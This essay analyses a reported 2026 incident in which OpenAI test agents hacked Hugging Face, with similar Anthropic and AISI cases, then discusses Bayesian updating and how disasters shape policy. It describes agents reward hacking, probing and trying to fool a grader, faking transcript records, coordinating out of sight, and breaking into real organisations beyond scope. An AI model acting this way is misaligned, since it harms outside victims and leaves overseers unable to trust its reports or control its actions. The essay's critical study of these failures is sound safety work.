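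The agents were skilled at breaking in, but they badly misread the test. To pass ExploitGym, an agent has to submit a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got into its target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to reconstruct the flags without attacking the targets. Most did not trust this shortcut, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so by 9 July the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they already knew. Instead, they went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how to fool the check they expected.

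### Whether anyone told them to

OpenAI had told each agent to attack one program through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts to see whether the agents had misunderstood this, and found none in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

OpenAI had not set out to build a badly behaved model either. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, and the other 5 per cent or so ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity classifiers switched off. Researchers sometimes train models to comply with every request, or to misbehave so that they can study the results, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the internal model was not trained in either way.

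The investigators also had an AI classify why agents joined, using the chains of thought of the 100 agents that began attacking Hugging Face in the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. Getting the grader's code, information about it or access to it was a reason for 97 agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts was a reason for 89. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, and 25 were following an assignment from another agent. The investigators did not check these labels in detail.

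OpenAI's technical report mostly describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think that most agents focused more on how the grader worked. An agent that studies how people check its work is more worrying than one that looks up an answer, because the same behavior could undermine other kinds of checking.

### The causes OpenAI found

OpenAI mostly blames *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It found examples in the internal model's training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, which the website's interface did not allow. The agent discovered that it had administrator rights and used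 them to change the time. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

The internal model was also being trained while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open, so it probably got some of its practice in breaking rules on the system it later abused. Willison (2026) suspected something similar on 8 August, before OpenAI published its full report. He thought the key to the incident might be that it began while OpenAI was training a new model.

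The agents were also very persistent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. A task's difficulty seems to have strongly affected whether agents discussed it, although agents with hard tasks worked for longer and so had more time to find the board.

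The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. That is well above 198. One possible explanation is that earlier models had "solved" some impossible tasks by other routes, which OpenAI's grader would have accepted. If so, the test had been giving credit for unintended solutions for some time before July.

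OpenAI traces the message board to training its agents to work in teams. It gives some agents an official tool for this and believes the habit spread to agents without the tool. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

Finally, OpenAI had left out much of the protection its products have. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with a product's software and standing instructions instead of the lighter set-up used for research. OpenAI's statement attributes the drop to ChatGPT's set-up. The technical report, which calls the experiments preliminary, attributes it to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,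 in another.

A hundredfold drop is large, but it is hard to tell from it what would have happened in July. A hundredth of the 700 attackers would be seven agents, which might never have found each other. However, a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. When agents recruit one another, an attack doesn't have to shrink in proportion to how often individual agents misbehave.

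OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This probably overstates how good the monitors are, because OpenAI improved their ability to spot this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for. An alert would also not have been enough on its own, since a different tool had raised one on 27 June and staff let the test continue.

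The table shows which of these findings anyone outside OpenAI has examined.

| Suggested cause | OpenAI's finding | What METR and Redwood Research examined |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Cheating became more common during training | The cheating in July, but not the training |
| Persistence on unsolved tasks | 198 of 898 tasks, and 93% of those on the board | The role of impossible tasks, but not these figures |
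| Improvised communication | Serious cases rose during training | The July message board in detail, but not its origins in training |
| Agents adopting each other's goals | Agents trusted instructions from their peers too readily | Yes, in messages and transcripts |
| Reduced safeguards | Misbehaviour can fall more than a hundredfold in a product set-up | No, though they think the classifiers would probably have blocked many actions |
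| Missing monitors | An alert would have come more than a day before the break-in | No |

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts they read came from those seven days. There is therefore independent support for the account of what happened in July, but not for OpenAI's explanation of how the behaviour arose or for its most reassuring claim, that the safeguards in its products would have prevented most of it.

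METR has asked for much more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants outsiders to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. It thinks this could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes.

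OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. None of these conditions is rare on its own, even if the combination is. OpenAI admits in the same report that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure that every problem has a proper solution. OpenAI also wants its models to persist and work in teams, because both make them more useful.

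OpenAI's two documents also differ on human error. The public statement accepts that people at OpenAI made a mistake, saying that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report says "could have", which leaves this open. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, treats this difference as serious.

### Whether it has happened elsewhere

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation. In each exercise, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden flag. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a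 misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and when Claude struggled to reach the target, it attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.

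Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Claude had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026.

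A newer internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it worked out that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic believes these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had a false belief about where it was. This seems right about how the runs began, but too generous about how some of them continued, because Opus 4.7 did not stop when it learned where it really was. Anthropic also suggests its newer models may respond better, but adds that three uncontrolled cases can't establish this.

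Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real company if it had the chance, because many of the runs may never have had a reachable target.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also saw agents exceed their intended scope while it was testing models from several developers. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the tests involved seven models, and AISI identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The actions failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm. One agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI called this sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained,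 potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters disabled. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, and that it had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI's rate of out-of-scope actions, 8 per cent of runs, therefore shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500, which counts only successful break-ins by agents with different instructions.

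Each case repeats only part of what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions, got past their isolation and knew they were out of bounds. Anthropic's agents had an open route to the internet and a reason to think nothing was real. AISI's agents had permission to be online and few stated limits. The Anthropic and AISI cases, together with one that Meta disclosed in August, make it hard to blame the July attack on one company's unusual model or one badly run test.

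All three sets of tests asked a model to hack something with its usual safeguards reduced, so they can't show how often agents would hack during ordinary office work. According to OpenAI's records, the agent that used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May was looking for a protein database file, for a training task that had nothing to do with hacking. This was far less serious than the July attack, but it suggests that an agent may use access nobody gave it even when its task doesn't involve hacking.

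### Faulty objectives and growing pains

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf attributes the incident to a faulty objective rather than a rogue system. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Planned Obsolescence similarly suggests that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator may help a system that is trying very hard to complete a task, so there is no need to assume a deeper motive.

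This fits much of the evidence. The agents were trying to pass a test, many had tasks that nobody could complete properly, and nearly all the sampled agents that joined the attack were interested in the grader. But attacking Hugging Face could not improve their scores, so the test's objective was not faulty in the simple sense of rewarding the attack. The agents' tendency to keep looking for a way around the rules seems to have come from training and to have persisted where it gained them nothing, so correcting the test would not be enough.

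The agents also did things that are hard to explain if each was only maximising its own score. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that hesitated to give up its very large remaining computing budget. Other agents encouraged it to do so, and it decided, "Sacrifice rational." It already believed that it had spoiled its own chances, so self-interest may partly explain its decision. Other agents wrote plainly that their actions would help their peers and not themselves.

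"A faulty objective" explains how the attack happened but doesn't make it less harmful. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials whether or not the agents meant harm. Khlaaf's reading is a good argument against calling the agents malicious, but it is no reason to expect such attacks to stop, because developers have not found a reliable way to write objectives without faults.

The computer scientist John Thickstun sees such incidents as growing pains and points out that the story is useful to a company seeking investors. Pinsent Masons likewise reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. OpenAI does have a commercial motive, which is a reason to be careful with its interpretations but not much reason to doubt the basic facts. The timing of Hugging Face's disclosure counts against a stunt, and AISI, which found its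 own case, is a government body with no model to sell. OpenAI also has an interest in convincing customers that its product is safe. The hundredfold drop helps it do that, and has had less outside scrutiny than the alarming parts of the story.

"Growing pains" implies that the problem will fade as developers gain experience. Some of it should, because developers can check whether a test machine is really offline and run monitors they already have. The AISI incident is a reason for doubt, because it began four days after OpenAI's public admission, at an institute that specialises in testing dangerous capabilities. More capable models may also get past precautions that were good enough for earlier models, as OpenAI's agents did when they got online again a day after the July tests resumed.

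### Loss of control

In a catastrophic loss of control, people could no longer stop or correct AI systems that were doing enormous harm. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

The agents' attempts to falsify their own records are probably the strongest evidence for this kind of worry. At least 20 per cent of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. If people can't trust the record of what an agent did, they may not know when to stop it.

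But the deception was narrow. In every case the investigators saw, the agent was trying to fool the automated grader, not a person. The successful fakes were small, obvious tests, although better ones might have escaped notice. The agents also left their plans in their chains of thought, where anyone could read them. OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to thwart human reviewers.

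Agents that give up their own runs for the group do not seem very attached to their own survival, which should reassure people who fear that an AI will resist being switched off. But the same behaviour is a problem for anyone who hopes to use AI systems to supervise each other, and the investigation itself faced this problem. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

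OpenAI and METR had agreed that the investigation would not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for judging the risk of catastrophe. An agent that will break into a company to pass a test might or might not refuse to do something that could kill people. The refusals on the message board show that some agents had limits, but the investigators found that ethical doubts very rarely restrained the agents. Nothing in July tested what they would refuse to do when lives were at stake.

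### How far a sceptic should move

*Bayes' rule* gives a way to work out how much an incident should change someone's estimate of catastrophe. The person's odds after the incident equal their odds before it, multiplied by a *likelihood ratio*:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the incident if a catastrophe is coming ÷ probability of the incident if it is not)

The sceptics' reported answers in Philip Tetlock's study, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, imply two such ratios. Very damaging incidents would raise their estimate from 0.10 per cent (odds of 1 to 999) to 0.25 per cent (1 to 399), a ratio of 999 ÷ 399, or about 2.5. A finding that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise it from 0.10 per cent to 1 per cent (1 to 99), a ratio of about 10.

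These answers also put an upper limit on how likely the sceptics thought the two events were. Someone whose estimate would rise from 0.10 to 1 per cent after a test result can't have thought that result more than 10 per cent likely, because their original estimate would then have been above 0.10 per cent. For the damaging incidents, the limit is 40 per cent. The figures summarise a group, so no single sceptic necessarily held both views, and they date from before agents could do what OpenAI's did in July.

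The attack on Hugging Face matches neither event. It killed nobody and did comparatively little damage, and it did not show that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A sceptic therefore has to choose a new ratio. The table shows how three possible ratios would change different starting estimates.

| Estimate before | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 2.5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
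| 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 14% | 22% | 53% |

The choice of ratio depends mostly on how surprising the attack would be if AI turns out well. Someone who agrees with Thickstun would expect careless tests of powerful hacking models to cause accidents whether or not it does. They might give the attack a 60 per cent chance if AI is safe in the long run and 90 per cent if it isn't, for a ratio of 1.5. Someone who had been confident that well-trained models would never knowingly attack an outside company should use a much higher ratio, because the attack showed they were wrong about something important. These numbers are illustrative, but a ratio much nearer 1.5 than 10 seems reasonable for anyone who already knew that models cheat on tests.

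The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases also have causes in common, so they are not independent evidence. Once someone knows that models will do this in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, another example is less surprising whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so it should change their estimate less. Multiplying the odds by a ratio of 2.5 for each case would overstate the evidence, raising a sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to about 1.5 per cent.

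An incident can also reduce the danger it reveals, by prompting a response. This is apparently why the worried participants in Tetlock's study expected damaging incidents to lower their estimates of the risk. How much anyone should change their estimate therefore also depends on what governments and companies do next.

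## How incidents change policy, and why they often fail to

An incident makes the next one less likely only if somebody responds to it. Political scientists have studied for about forty years why some disasters lead to new laws and others only to speeches. Their nearest term to "warning shot" is *focusing event*, a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. Most of their evidence comes from earthquakes, oil spills and similar disasters, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but it covers far more cases than exist in AI safety.

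### Focusing events and the three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book about how problems get onto a government's agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, describe his model as three streams of activity:

- *Problems*: the issues that compete for officials' attention.
- *Policies*: the solutions that experts, officials and campaigners have already worked out.
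- *Politics*: which party holds power, what interest groups want, and what elected officials believe the public mood to be.

Policy can stall for years because a government knows about a problem but can't find a solution that anyone likes, or because campaigners are promoting a solution to a problem nobody cares about. When people care about a problem and an acceptable solution exists, a *policy window* opens, and those who have a proposal ready can push it through. The window usually closes when the press and the public lose interest.

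A disaster directly affects only the first stream. It may also change the public mood, but someone still has to draft a law and find the votes to pass it.

Kingdon's definition of a focusing event included powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, who has studied disaster policy since the 1990s, narrowed it so that researchers could count cases. He defines a *potential* focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or community, or suggests that greater harm to it is possible. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time.

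The term "potential focusing event" avoids the problem with defining a warning shot by how many people it persuades, because observers can recognise such an event on the day it happens and find out later whether it changed anything. The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition fairly well. OpenAI had anticipated parts of it for weeks, but officials and the public mostly learned about it from the same announcements in July.

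Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The response depended heavily on who had already organised around the problem. Scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake policy after each large earthquake, while hurricanes had no equally organised group behind them. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is probably the clearest example of an incident changing policy. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill law for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the spill. Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, examines what turns attention into new policy, including press coverage, a large affected public, advocacy groups and existing policy ideas.

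Public attention to an incident is often not enough to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite American school shootings, which dominate the news but seldom change the law. On such a divisive issue, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to keep the other side's proposals off the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity to change policy, and that governments usually act after several similar events. This supports Kokotajlo's view that a series of minor incidents could do as much as one dramatic warning.

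Officials may also find it easier to support new rules after a sudden event if they can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it, because they can then blame chance instead of admitting to a failure. Published forecasts of AI incidents make that excuse harder to use, which is awkward for the people who have spent years making them.

Even a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned from a disaster, since it may only give more money to existing programmes. A better test is whether people do anything differently the next time. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that official "lessons learned" reports are often written to prove that someone in authority has done something, and have little to do with the real causes. *Lessons We Don't Learn* describes a similar problem in the emergency services, where identifying a lesson is fairly straightforward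 but learning it is much harder, and cites anecdotal evidence that responders repeat the same mistakes.

### What it takes to move a whole industry

Kingdon was writing about governments. Industries have an extra difficulty because their firms compete. A firm that takes an expensive precaution pays the full cost but shares the benefit with its rivals, because an accident would also frighten their customers and bring them stricter rules.

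Suppose an industry has 20 firms. A precaution costs each firm $10 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident at that firm by one percentage point. An accident would cost the firm responsible $500 million and each of the other 19 firms $100 million. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

- Benefit to a firm from its own precaution: 1% × $500 million = $5 million
- Benefit to the same firm if the other 19 also take the precaution: 19 × 1% × $100 million = $19 million

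A firm that acts alone spends $10 million to gain $5 million. If all 20 firms act, each spends $10 million to gain $24 million and is $14 million better off. But a firm does best when the other 19 act and it doesn't, because it then gains $19 million without spending anything. An agreement among the firms will therefore tend to fail unless refusing to act costs a firm more than $5 million, perhaps through a fine or a higher insurance premium.

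An incident can change this only if three conditions hold. It has to show that all firms share the danger, so that they stop treating the accident as one competitor's bad luck. It has to make inaction costly for every firm, usually because a regulator, an insurer or a large customer starts to penalise those that do nothing. And, with some luck, a remedy has already been worked out. Otherwise the policy window may close while people are still arguing about what to do. These conditions roughly match Kingdon's problems, politics and policies.

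Firms need less outside pressure to adopt a cheaper remedy. If the precaution in the example cost $4 million instead of $10 million, every firm would have reason to take it on its own.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began losing cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

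Two weeks later President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported at the end of October. It put less blame on the equipment than on the operators' training and instructions, and on the attitudes of the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Companies with reactors from other manufacturers could have dismissed a mechanical fault, but every company had operators to train, so they all shared the danger.

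The commission also found an earlier warning the industry had missed. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there made a similar mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, and nothing serious happened. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to send operators clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

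In December 1979, about nine months after the accident, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade their own plants. They could copy the US Navy, which had run reactors under strict rules for decades, and they chose a retired admiral from its nuclear programme to lead the institute. They also stood to lose money if they did nothing, because the NRC could shut a plant down and the industry's insurer later linked its premiums to INPO's grades. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because every company now knew that one careless competitor could ruin them all.

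INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, took much longer to become effective than to set up. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it succeeded only after the NRC, a regulator with legal powers, had stepped in. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant during the 1980s, with little result. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

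Some things did not change. The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but the government kept the five and gave their chairman more power. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which may make companies franker but prevents the public from checking its work. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 warning, found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC and INPO had both been inspecting the plant while the hole was forming.

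### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Morris released his self-copying program on 2 November 1988. He had meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly until they could do nothing else. People at the time estimated that it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, but this was little better than a guess. The worm did not destroy files, but administrators lost days of work. Some disconnected their machines to protect them and so could not receive the emails explaining how to remove the worm.

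Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for the first computer emergency response team (CERT), a permanent group at Carnegie Mellon University. It gave administrators someone to call and a trusted source of warnings. Other organisations and countries copied the idea, and in 1990 a group of these teams formed an international forum to share information.

The response was even faster than the one after Three Mile Island, mainly because it required so little. DARPA already funded much of the research network and could pay for the team itself. The remedy was also obvious, because experts at several universities had just spent a few days improvising the work a CERT would do. The second condition hardly mattered, because nobody had to stop selling a product or submit to an inspection.

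The Morris worm led to better emergency response but did much less to prevent emergencies, because the CERT could advise people but couldn't make software companies write safer programs or make administrators install patches. In July 2001 another worm, Code Red, infected more than 350,000 computers in less than a day through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier.

### COVID-19 and Soares's argument

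The COVID-19 pandemic shows that a large warning is not enough to transform policy. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the eight-criteria framework discussed earlier, puts the pandemic's excess deaths at 15 to 35 million. It also lists measures that societies could have bought since then, such as stocks of protective equipment, wastewater testing for new diseases, and filters or ultraviolet light to clean indoor air. Societies have bought surprisingly little of this.

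In 2022 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used the Covid pandemic to test the idea that warning shots change policy. Early in 2021 he had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to get governments to take biological risks seriously as practice for AI. One possible goal was a worldwide ban on *gain-of-function* research, which gives a virus or bacterium new abilities, sometimes making it more dangerous. Soares thought this should be far easier than controlling AI, because governments often pay for the research themselves and he saw little support for it beyond a small group of scientists. AI has huge commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. By his account, people tried hard and achieved almost nothing. He argued that if governments can't manage the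 easier problem after millions of deaths, people shouldn't plan on them managing the harder one after a smaller warning.

Research on the early American response partly supports him. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 dominated the agenda in Congress and the press. In their model, a one-standard-deviation rise in cases went with almost 70 per cent more entries in the Congressional Record and more than 300 per cent more stories in the *New York Times*. Congress passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. These laws paid for relief, testing and treatment, but none changed existing institutions to prevent the next pandemic. The study ends in the autumn of 2020, when Congress was still dealing with the emergency, so it can't show what legislators learned afterwards.

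It also gives a reason to treat COVID-19 as an unusual case. The pandemic fails three of the four parts of Birkland's definition because it was not sudden by the standards of an earthquake, it was not confined to one place, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. It was also a catastrophe, and officials trying to keep hospitals open have little time to think about the next pandemic. A smaller incident leaves them free to prepare.

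One reader of Soares's essay objected that governments had responded strongly to other dangers, sometimes before anyone was hurt. Programmers repaired the "millennium bug" before the year 2000, astronomers track asteroids that might hit the Earth, and the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Governments sometimes handle a hard problem better than an easier one, so their response to COVID-19 is only one data point. A defender of Soares replied that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these problems. On this view, what matters is whether outside advisers can get a government to perform better than it ever has, and the pandemic was the closest available test.

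Others doubted that advocates had tried very hard. A British reader had found pandemic policy easy to influence and was mainly disappointed that so few people were trying. Another reader said that supporters of pandemic preparedness had enough contacts in the administration to get $30 billion into President Biden's main spending plan, but not enough public support to keep it there. In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognized problem and a ready policy, but not enough political support.

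Soares's test is also weak because nobody has established where the virus came from. If it came from an animal market, a ban on gain-of-function research might still be wise, but it would not be the obvious lesson. The politics also changed later. In May 2025 President Trump, whose officials favoured the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory, ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The same month, the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States and with a central part on sharing samples still unfinished.

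"Approximately nothing" was therefore too strong, or at least too early. One reply to Soares noted that campaigners outside AI safety expect a major reform to take six to ten years. But this does little to support the hope he was attacking, because a response that comes five years after the warning is of little use if the next, more dangerous system arrives within one year.

### Why waiting for a warning is a poor plan

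The simplest reason not to rely on a warning is that people get used to things. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls this "frog boiling", citing drones that drop tear gas. Their use in 2018 and 2024 angered people in the affected regions but led to no lasting response, and the press now covers robot assaults in Ukraine as defence-industry news. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that AI now improves too steadily for most people to notice, much as a spectator beside a track can barely tell a car passing at 150 miles an hour from one passing at 400. The essay also suggests that one event may not unite people, because they no longer share the same sources of news and their fears about AI vary too widely, from lost jobs to extinction.

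The finding that governments act after several similar events can hold even as the public loses interest, provided someone keeps track of the events. Readers who see a story about an AI break-in each month may find each one less striking than the last, but an official with a list of twelve, described in the same way and with the damage recorded, can see a trend. Someone has to start that list before public interest fades, because nobody is likely to reconstruct it later.

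Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks most of the work of making an incident an effective warning has to be done before it happens. She argues that an incident works as a warning when people already know it would confirm that AI is dangerous, they recognise it quickly, and it points to something they should do next. She imagines an AI that manages intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The first reports might mention a power cut at one hospital and a faulty update at another. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story.

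Elmore's main example of a successful warning is her own reaction to ChatGPT, which led her to leave a career in another field. She had spent years thinking about whether a machine could learn to use language, so she understood at once what ChatGPT meant. One person's experience is weak evidence, but the precedents fit her argument. The electricity companies could copy the Navy in 1979, and Congress had been debating oil-spill law long before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

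Elmore's argument leaves room for preparing for warning shots, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to forget about them. If groundwork decides whether a warning succeeds, it matters which groundwork people do. Commenters on her essay suggested keeping finished proposals in reserve, getting to know officials before asking them for anything, and avoiding claims now that would damage an advocate's credibility later. Elmore agreed with all of this. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the related point that an international body already supervising AI development might learn from a near escape and be more careful, while developers who do not understand the danger may not learn much from the same event.

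People may also recognize a warning and still respond in the wrong way. *Warning shots* uses the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. After the Second World War, the government adviser Vannevar Bush had proposed an American science foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million, but Congress gave it only $3.5 million in its first full year. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress passed a law to spend far more on education, and by 1959 the foundation's budget had tripled. The shock made Americans race the Soviet Union, and an AI incident could also lead governments to race if they conclude that they need better AI than their rivals, or that only AI can defend against AI.

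Other shocks led to policies that had little to do with the event. An article by Birkland on The Society Pages describes how Vice President Dick Cheney and his allies used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to press for an invasion of Iraq, although Iraq had nothing to do with them. The government also rebuilt much of its emergency management around terrorism. Birkland (2009) questions whether officials learned the right lessons, because Hurricane Katrina later showed how badly prepared the country was for a natural disaster.

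One of Soares's colleagues imagined a warning shot in 2023 and human-level AI in 2050. He guessed that the warning would have an 85 per cent chance of making no major difference, a 12 per cent chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3 per cent chance of making it a lot better. He called such figures very unreliable, and they depend on his belief that good outcomes require many things to go right at once, which frightened people are unlikely to manage. Even someone who accepts the figures has a reason to prepare. If four out of five large effects would be harmful, a better proposal in the right hands could prevent a great deal of damage, although people who want to speed up AI can prepare proposals too.

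Elmore also objects on moral grounds. Her work is meant to prevent disasters, so she refuses to hope for one, and she finds it callous to look forward to one for the sake of easier campaigning. Hoping for a warning could also tempt people to exaggerate a weak one or let an incident continue. *Preparing for a warning shot*, the essay that recommends making commitments in advance, therefore advises advocates to discourage anyone from manufacturing warnings.

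Her objection applies to hoping for an incident, but advocates can prepare for one without wanting it, as hospitals do when they rehearse for train crashes. They also don't need anyone to get hurt, because an election, a change of minister or an alarming test result can also create an opportunity to change policy.

### Commitments made before the event

A company or government can decide in advance what it will do if a particular event happens. This leaves less to argue about in the days after an incident, when the people involved are frightened, short of information and keen to protect themselves. A written threshold also helps counter habituation, because it stays the same even if people have grown used to events that would once have shocked them.

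Nuclear plants already work like this. A plant's licence lists safety equipment that must be working. If some of it fails and the operators can't repair it within a set number of hours, they must shut the reactor down, so they don't have to debate whether the fault is alarming enough.

A useful commitment has to specify the event, the person who decides whether it has happened, the action and the deadline. The table gives three invented examples for AI.

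| Event | Who confirms it | Action and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's agent breaks into an outside organisation | The organisation or an independent investigator | The developer stops all similar tests the same day and tells the organisation what it knows |
| Two developers report such break-ins within a year | A public body that collects incident reports | Every developer searches its own records and publishes the results within a month |
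| A break-in happens despite safeguards that a developer had called sufficient | An independent investigator | The developer releases no more capable model until the investigator has tested new safeguards |

Good triggers are hard to write. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would release money to poor countries once an outbreak met certain conditions, including that at least twelve weeks had passed since it began. COVID-19 met the conditions only at the end of March 2020, after it had spread around the world. The bonds then paid out just under $200 million, as their terms required, but too late to contain the pandemic.

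A vague trigger has the opposite fault, because a company can always say that the evidence is not yet strong enough. A small, temporary first response, such as stopping one type of test for a week, probably helps. People can then act on incomplete evidence and save more disruptive measures for a confirmed finding.

Elmore would rather teach people a general understanding of AI risk than specific scenarios, because nobody can predict what form an incident will take. Her advice is still compatible with a commitment that names an observable act, such as an agent breaking into an outside organisation, and leaves open how or why it happens.

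Enforcement is the greater weakness. Like the firms in the earlier example, a company that promises to stop may decide it would lose too much by keeping its word while its competitors carry on. A commitment is more reliable if the company would lose a licence, its insurance or a large contract by breaking it. The commitment also needs an outside judge, since the company may hold most of the evidence.

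### Questions to ask about any incident

Three precedents are too few to prove a rule, and people remember them partly because they were unusual. They do suggest what to check after an incident, before anyone knows how it will turn out:

1. **Did officials and the public learn about it suddenly and together?** If the news came out slowly, or only specialists noticed, the event may never reach the agenda.
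2. **Do investigators agree on the cause?** Competing explanations give everyone a reason to wait, and a wrong one can lead to a remedy for a different problem.
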